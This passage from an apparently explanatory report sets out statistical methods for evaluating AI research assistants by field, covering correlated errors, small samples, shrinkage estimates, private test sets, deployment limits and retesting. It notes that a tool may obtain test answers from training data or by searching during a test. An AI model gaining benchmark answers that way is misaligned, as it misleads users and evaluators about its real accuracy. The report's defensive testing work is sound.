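Errors cluster within reports, so the formula for correlated AI judges is useful here too. If a tester checks *m* claims per report and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* claims count as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With ten claims from each of 30 reports and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 claims count as about 107. Finding no serious errors then supports an upper limit of about 2.8% on the serious error rate, instead of 1%. The tester should also count how many reports contain a serious error. If none of the 30 does, the tester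 can conclude only that fewer than about one report in ten has one.

### When a gap between fields may be chance

In *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately GPT-4 extracted details from study abstracts in three fields, using ten studies per field. Its answers were complete and correct 82% of the time for clinical trials, 80% for animal studies and 72% for social science. The researchers ran the test at a three-day hackathon in December 2023, and the model is now long outdated.

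The samples are too small for a developer to conclude that the tool is weaker in social science. Even if every answer were independent, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap would run from −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. The researchers asked for seven details from each clinical abstract and 11 from each social science abstract, so the interval would be wider if errors cluster within abstracts.

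The four extra social science questions do not explain the gap. GPT-4 got 30 of the 40 answers to them right, so its social science score on the seven questions shared by all three fields was about 70%. The choice of studies might explain the gap. All ten clinical abstracts described randomised trials, which made them the most uniform group, and study design was the detail GPT-4 most often got wrong overall. A test with ten economics trials and ten observational studies of patients might have put social science ahead.

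A tester would need about 274 independent answers per field to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 82% and 72%. If each abstract yields seven answers, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the tester would need about 63 abstracts per field.

### Borrowing strength from other fields

A statistical model can make small samples more useful by combining a field's own result with the average for all fields:

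estimate = *w* × field's result + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *v*)

Here *v* is the sampling variance of the field's result and *τ*² is the variance between fields. A field with few questions has a large *v*, so its estimate moves closer to the average.

Suppose a tool averages 90% accuracy across fields, and its accuracy in each field typically differs from that average by four points, so *τ*² is 16. In climate science it gets 14 of 20 questions right, or 70%. With 20 questions and accuracy around 90%, the sampling variance is about 45, so *w* is 0.26 and the model's estimate for climate science is 85%. If the low score was bad luck, 85% is probably closer to the truth than 70%. Over many fields, these estimates have smaller errors on average than the raw scores.

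But the tool may really be that weak in climate science, perhaps because its index holds few climate papers. The model's estimate would then be 15 points too high. The raw score is a reason to suspect this, since a tool that was 90% accurate would get 14 or fewer right out of 20 only about 1% of the time. With 200 questions and the same 70% score, the estimate would fall to about 74%.

A developer should publish each field's raw result beside the modelled one, and should not approve an assistant for one field because it did well in others. Pooling only similar fields, such as cardiology and kidney medicine, also helps.

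NIST recommends considering a broader family, generalised linear mixed models, which can include an effect for each question as well as each field. NIST tried them on the results of 22 language models and found that chemistry questions were especially hard in one science test. These mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. Developers can also use them to decide what to test next. If a tool gets some questions right on every run and others wrong on every run, adding questions will help. If its answers to the same question keep changing, repeating runs will also help.

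### Leaked questions and missing sources

As with published reviews, a research assistant can get test answers from its model's training data or by searching during the test. DRACO's tasks and marking criteria are public, so a tester who uses them should block the pages that host them and check the search logs.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes keeping a large share of test questions private and using them to check for leaks. Suppose a tool scores 88% on 200 public questions and 79% on 200 private ones drawn in the same way. The nine-point gap has a 95% interval of about 2 to 16 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A company that hosts an assistant can see whatever a tester types into it, so private questions don't stay private forever. The tester needs either an agreement that the company won't train on the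 questions or a supply of new ones.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access. Researchers can contribute datasets from their own fields and receive results comparing leading models, which could suit fields that lack good tests.

Fresh questions also prevent leaks. Some of Wang and colleagues' tasks require information up to the day of the test, so an old answer isn't enough. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) presents 100 questions on science and world events in a format that makes it easy to add more. But new questions may be harder than old ones. A developer can check for this by keeping a private set of questions unchanged. If accuracy drops from 90% to 85% on the new questions but stays at 90% on the fixed set, the drop probably comes more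 from harder questions than from a change in the tool.

Weak results in a field may also come from missing sources. To measure coverage, a developer could ask specialists for 200 key works in each field and count how many the index holds, and how many it holds in full text. Suppose it holds 190 of the medical works but only 120 of the economics works, because many economists publish working papers. If the tool finds 90 of those 120, it has found 45% of the 200 key works in economics. Better ranking could raise that to 60% at most, and going further would require more sources. In Lau and Golder's test of Elicit, by contrast, the problem was mostly ranking.

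### Restricting the tool where it is weak

Once each field has a result, the developer can apply limits chosen in advance. In this fictional example, the limit for serious errors is 2%. Each answer is one randomly chosen claim from a separate report, and each end of the plausible range for the serious error rate has 95% confidence. The developer opens the tool to all users in a field if the whole range is below 2%, and switches it off there if the whole range is above 2%. Otherwise, users must check every claim against its source.

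| Field | Claims checked | Correct (95% interval) | Serious errors | Plausible rate of serious errors | Key works in the index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 400 | 93% (90–95%) | 2 | 0.1–1.6% | 95% | Open |
| Education | 300 | 92% (88–95%) | 0 | 0–1.0% | 88% | Open |
| Economics | 300 | 85% (81–89%) | 9 | 1.6–5.2% | 60% | Check every claim |
| Climate science | 60 | 90% (80–95%) | 0 | 0–4.9% | 71% | Check every claim |
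| Law | 200 | 75% (69–80%) | 14 | 4.3–10.7% | 52% | Off |

Across all domains, 88% of the claims are correct and 2.0% contain a serious error, which would make the whole tool look borderline. The tool made no serious errors in climate science, but 60 claims are too few to approve it for use in that field. If the next 89 climate claims are also free of serious errors, the total of 149 will be enough.

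When a developer tests many fields, some will pass by luck. If 20 fields all had serious-error rates just above 2%, about one of them would still meet the rule for opening. A developer can guard against this by retesting newly opened fields with different questions. The software also has to identify which field a question belongs to. A question about whether a malaria drug is worth its cost belongs to both medicine and economics, and the stricter field's rule should apply.

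### Testing again after a change

Perplexity's two results on DRACO show why a retest needs to cover every field. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the overall score by 3.3 points and the finance score by almost 15, but scores fell in four of the ten categories, including by ten points on needle-in-a-haystack tasks. Each category has so few tasks that some of those drops may be chance, but someone who relied on the tool for needle-in-a-haystack searches would want to know about the lower score before the switch.

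The best way to compare the two versions is to give them the same questions and count how many answers the new one fixes and how many it breaks. If it fixes 18 answers and breaks six, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time if fixing and breaking were equally likely. If it fixes 42 and breaks 30, the net gain is the same 12 answers, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

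Some answers change even without a model update. When Schmidt and colleagues sent GPT-4 identical requests twice, 7% of its text answers differed in substance. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect from chance alone. To save money, a developer can run only the dangerous questions and a small sample from each field after minor updates, and the full test before a major release.

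### Who should run the tests, and what should they publish?

Developers have to run most of the tests, because they change their tools every few weeks and can see the questions users actually ask. Specialists in each field should define the errors and score the answers. An outside group should hold the private test questions and run the test whose result the developer advertises. Elicit offers free use of its tool, and advice on getting good results, to people who plan to publish a comparison of it with human researchers or rival products. This makes independent tests cheaper, but the advice may raise the score above what ordinary users would see, so evaluators should disclose any advice they received.

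Published guidance covers much of what a test report needs. The RAISE recommendations set out responsibilities for those who build or use AI tools for evidence synthesis. TRIPOD-LLM is a reporting checklist for studies of language models in medicine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing, running and reporting automated tests. NIST published another draft in August for organisations that need their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing them.

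ISED asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, method, exact model and settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. For a research assistant, outsiders also need:

- the date of every run, since the web and the index change
- the number of questions in each field and how the developer chose them
- the marking criteria, the judge's version and instructions, and the human scores used to check it
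- a list of refusals, failed runs and answers from substitute models
- the full text of the answers, with the sources as they stood that day.

Later results on DRACO show what goes wrong without these details. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a public leaderboard last updated in June 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% in Anthropic's own test with a Claude judge. The same model scored 58.8% in OpenRouter's test with a Gemini judge. The original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available, so nobody can rerun the published scoring exactly. A developer that has kept the old answers and their human scores can give both to a new judge and measure how much of a score difference comes from the judge.

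The leaderboard also lists Claude Fable 5 at 65.3%, but on only 93 of the 100 tasks, because content filters blocked the other seven. Counting those seven as zero would give 60.7%. If most of them were medical questions, that fact would be more useful to a hospital than either percentage.
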